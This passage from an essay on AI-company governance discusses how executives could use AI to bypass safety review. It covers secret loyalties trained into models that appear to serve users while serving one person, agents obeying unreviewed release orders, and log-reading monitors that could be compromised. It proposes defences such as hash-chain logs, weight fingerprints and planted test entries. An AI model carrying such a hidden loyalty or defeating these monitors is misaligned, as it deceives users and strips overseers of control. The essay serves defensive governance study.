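Letting an outsider appoint some overseers would reduce the risk that overseers are chosen by their friends, though a government official in that role might bring political pressure. A simpler safeguard is to publish the rules that bind the overseers. loops urged Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the Trust chooses directors. An employee who could read both would know how many people an executive had to win over before the Trust could no longer check the executive's power,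 and would be more likely to notice if this began to happen.

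## Records when AI systems do most of the work

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, an unreviewed release might go ahead unless someone in Daniel's position wrote to the right person in time. If AI systems ran the servers, the chief executive could give the order to one of them, and there might be no employee in Daniel's position to write to anyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of an entire country, and it counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to try.

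### From many helpers to none

Their argument runs as follows.

1. **Leaders need other people.** Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or tell someone about it.
2. **AI could replace those people.** Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that is better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, perhaps running as millions of copies.
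3. **The AI could answer to one leader.** It might obey that leader openly or have a hidden loyalty, or the leader might keep the best systems from everyone else.
4. **A leader could therefore act almost alone.** Nobody's refusal would stop the plan, and perhaps nobody else would know about it.

An executive needs far less to take control of a safety decision than to stage a military coup. AI that could do Ruth's and Daniel's jobs would be enough. Davidson has doubts about the military part. He told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that armed forces may use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and that one company might find it very hard to secretly control them all. That makes a coup less likely, but it hardly affects the chance of an unreviewed release.

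The executive also needn't plan any of this. A company might replace staff with AI just to save money, and fewer people would then be watching its chief executive.

The people leaders need are a less reliable check than the argument suggests. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff used their importance to the company to bring their chief executive back. Still, people notice things and talk about them, which matters even if nobody refuses an order. Suppose ten people work on each release, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting a skipped review. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With two people, it is 19%. A company could therefore lose most of this protection well before AI had replaced everyone.

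### How much of the work AI does now

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that the dangers they described depended on AI much more capable than the systems then available. AI companies have since handed a good deal of their work to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase. The Decoder reported that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear.

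In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a more useful measure of who directs the work than the amount of code. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it while people give high-level instructions and supervise. By this definition, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure was for August, up from below 1% in February, according to a Chinese-language article by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. About 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at once, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

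AI has therefore taken over much of the work at Anthropic without removing the people. A chief executive there would still have to deal with the staff who supervise research. The figures don't cover the staff who approve or carry out releases. But a supervisor who gives a broad instruction and reads the result sees much less than an engineer who writes each line. Claude probably leads a larger share by now, given how fast that share rose between February and August.

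### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, because it would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. If the AI systems that help build the next model had this loyalty, they could pass it on to that model and, through it, to later ones. A few compromised systems inside one company could eventually lead to many outside it, including in governments and armies.

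Davidson and colleagues see senior insiders, especially chief executives, as the greatest risk, though government officials, foreign adversaries or other employees might also try this. A chief executive can demand unmonitored access to the most capable models, perhaps arguing that it would save time or reduce legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. A chief executive also has a large say in who gets computing power. As AI takes over research, fewer people remain who might ask what a training run is for.

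Davidson and colleagues thought it would be technically very difficult in 2025 to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

Old records could also expose the executive. Davidson pointed out to Filan that if a company trained a secret loyalty into a model and somebody stored a copy, a new kind of test might reveal the loyalty five years later. Records of the training data might reveal it too. An executive can't know what future tests will find, so keeping old models and training data where no executive can delete them may deter executives from trying to train in a secret loyalty.

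Filan suggested that an executive who can train an AI to deceive everyone else should worry that it is deceiving the executive too. Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than outsiders do, which could give it good reason to trust its own system. But he agreed that companies worried about this would be more cautious. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

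These obstacles might not protect the safety committee in Ruth and Daniel's company. An AI agent that ran the servers could release the model out of ordinary obedience, because the chief executive told it to and nobody had instructed it to check with the committee. Davidson and colleagues also propose a rule for this situation: a company's AI shouldn't help executives do anything that would undermine the board's ability to oversee them.

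### What could take a witness's place

Most of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose would leave evidence people could check later. They want companies to log how staff, including executives, use AI systems internally, and to review the logs alongside each user's duties. A safety researcher may have a good reason to train a model with a hidden goal, such as testing whether colleagues can detect it, but a chief executive probably doesn't. Some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so a reviewer needs the history as well as the latest request. The company could allow most work of this kind and check it afterwards, but require several people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power.

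Davidson and colleagues also want several people to review all the code used to develop a model, and different human teams to control different stages of the work, even once AI could do all of it. An executive would then have to win over more than one team. But reviewing all the code becomes harder as AI writes more of it. If an engineer goes from making ten changes a week to making 80, and two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every change, their combined reviewing time rises from five hours a week to 40. Each such engineer would then need the equivalent of a full-time reviewer.

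Winsome Marketing reports that human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic and that the company added an automated Claude reviewer, which catches roughly a third of bugs before they reach production. Bugs are accidents, so this rate is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would catch something an executive had requested. Claude also wrote most of the code it is reviewing.

A short fingerprint of a model's weights could help people confirm that they are all talking about the same model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. A hash function computes the fingerprint from the file of weights, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a fingerprint immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and regularly checking that the model still matches it.

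If the safety committee recorded the fingerprint of each model it approved, Daniel could compare it with the fingerprint of the file he was about to put on the servers. If the two matched, he would know that the committee had approved this exact model. The model could still have a secret loyalty, because somebody could have trained one into it before the committee approved it.

To find such a loyalty, auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, and the code and its change history. Davidson and colleagues prefer independent auditors, but if a company won't give outsiders full access, they suggest giving internal teams more access than outsiders. That would leave the most sensitive checks to people the chief executive may be able to fire.

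They also propose that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. An AI agent in Daniel's job could do something similar on a smaller scale. When ordered to release a model, it would look for the committee's approval and message the committee's secretary if it found none.

False alarms could make such alerts useless. If a company's agents made a billion decisions a month and wrongly raised the alarm over one in a million, the secretary would receive 1,000 false alarms a month and might overlook a real one. A missing approval is a good trigger because an agent can easily check for it, whereas even lawyers may disagree about whether an executive is seizing power.

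Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They expect that removing them would be harder if the safeguards take up little time and supporters have argued for them convincingly.

### A log that outsiders can check

Whoever runs the computer that stores an ordinary log can usually edit the log. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect any later change. One common design is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

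As a simple example, suppose a computer turns each entry into a three-digit number. To get an entry's fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Its number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the chief executive asks for a release on Friday | 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
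| Tuesday: the committee has not reviewed the model | 275 | 412 × 7 + 275 = 3,159 | 159 |
| Wednesday: the chief executive orders the release to go ahead | 638 | 159 × 7 + 638 = 1,751 | 751 |

On Wednesday evening, the company sends the latest fingerprint, 751, to an outside auditor. On Thursday, someone rewrites Tuesday's entry to say that the committee has reviewed the model, and the new wording has the number 290. Tuesday's fingerprint becomes 174, because 412 × 7 + 290 = 3,174. Wednesday's becomes 856, because 174 × 7 + 638 = 1,856. The auditor later asks for the log, repeats the calculation and gets 856 instead of 751, so someone must have changed the log.

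This works only because an outside auditor has the number. If the company held the only copy, whoever rewrote the entry could also replace 751 with 856. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries in the meantime, so the company could send a fingerprint every hour without revealing its secrets.

Multiplying by 7 is too weak a rule for real systems, because a forger could also replace Wednesday's entry with one whose number was 533, and the chain would end in 751 again. Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which there is no publicly known practical way to find such a replacement.

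With a good hash function, a matching fingerprint is extremely strong evidence that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries since the auditor received the fingerprint. It can't reveal changes made before then, which is a reason to send fingerprints often. If the company destroys the log, the fingerprint can't restore it, but the auditor could still show that the log existed.

The chain also can't prove that the company entered every event. If the chief executive gave an order to a colleague by telephone, the log might contain nothing about it. A second record kept by different people can expose some of these gaps. Suppose a data centre reports that the company's chips ran for a total of 1,000,000 hours in a week, but the log accounts for only 940,000. The missing 60,000 hours may have an innocent explanation, such as maintenance, but an auditor would know to ask about them.

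A hash chain cannot prove that an entry is true. If the chief executive falsely told an AI agent that the committee had waived its review, and the agent recorded the waiver as a fact, the chain would preserve the false statement. But if the entry also recorded who had made the claim, the committee could later use it as evidence of what the chief executive had told the agent and when, without relying on anyone's memory.

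### What companies should disclose about the AI they use themselves

Outsiders can ask for the right logs only if they know which AI systems a company is using, and companies often use new models internally for months before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes that an independent board decide whether a company may use a highly advanced system internally, who may use it and for what. The board could also review daily use and regularly audit people's permissions.

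Stix and colleagues propose that before a company begins using an AI system internally, it should describe the system's capabilities and the safety work on it to selected government agencies and the staff allowed to use it. The company would also give them the rules on who may use the system, so an employee could notice if an executive broke those rules. The public would receive only an outline of these arrangements, partly because detailed information about one company's progress could make its competitors hurry.

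Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out the possible disclosures in more detail.

| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how much computing power they use | Competitors learn the company's plans and speed up |
| Use | What the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Competitors learn its methods |
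| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models and has tested that monitoring | Attackers learn about weaknesses |
| Governance | Which uses it bans, how staff can report problems, and how many people have access and how senior they are | The company looks bad, or avoids looking for problems it would have to disclose |

To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. They want a new disclosure whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement.

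Charnock and colleagues single out four disclosures that would bring large benefits with little burden or risk. One is the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, which outsiders could use to notice that human witnesses are disappearing. The four don't include the number and seniority of people with access to the company's best model. They probably should if the aim is to stop one person from taking control, because a company where three executives can use that model needs much closer attention than one where 500 researchers can.

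Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify what a company writes about its internal models. Direct access makes this easier. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. METR has also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared an unpublished document that included an internal review and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

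Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents. Their independence will depend partly on whether an executive who dislikes their findings can end the arrangement.

### The cost of recording everything

Reviews and approvals slow people down. Davidson and colleagues also mention legal risk, since a company's opponents may demand its logs in court just as they demand minutes and emails.

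Logs of AI use are also a form of staff surveillance. People ask AI systems about half-formed ideas, private worries and sometimes their employer. If Ruth asked one whether SB 53 would protect her, an executive who could search the logs might learn about her complaint before the committee did. A company could reduce this danger by sealing the text of conversations unless an independent director approved a search. Records of actions, such as starting a large training run, changing someone's permissions or releasing a model, could be more open. The company would need to log executives' use in the same way as everyone else's, or the records would mostly give executives power over their staff.

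The logs would also be far too long for people to read. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026, according to 杨. Reading a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for more than 17,000 people. Anthropic's automated monitors blocked about 0.002% of the decisions, or roughly 20,000. About ten people could check those in a month at five minutes each, but they would see only the decisions the monitors had blocked.

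### Who controls the reader?

Only AI can read logs of that size, so whoever controls the AI that reads them largely decides what the directors find out. An executive who could change that AI's instructions would have much of the power that a tamper-evident log is meant to remove. An office that answers to the independent directors could run the AI instead, and the company could log every change to the AI's instructions and send fingerprints of those entries to outsiders.

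The AI that reads the logs could still have a secret loyalty itself. Davidson told Filan that if two companies trained their AI systems separately, each company's AI could audit the other's. A hidden loyalty in one system would not be strong evidence of a hidden loyalty in the other. But a company would be reluctant to let a competitor's AI read its internal logs, even on computers the competitor couldn't access. Cross-checking would also be less useful if one company were far ahead, because the other's AI might not be able to find what the leading company had hidden.

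People can check some of the AI reader's work themselves. Suppose an outside auditor picks 1% of the entries at random, regardless of what the AI flagged, and staff read them. Any one suspicious entry has only a 1% chance of being picked, but if an executive's plan leaves 100 of them, staff have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. They would still have to recognise it as suspicious, so the company would need to keep some people who understand the work well enough to do that.

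The directors could also test the reader by adding a few invented entries to the records, such as a release without an approval, and giving the auditor a sealed list of them so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. If the reader missed them, the directors would know not to rely on it when it reported no problems. If it found a real release without an approval, it could send one open message to the whole safety committee, which would make the release common knowledge among its members.
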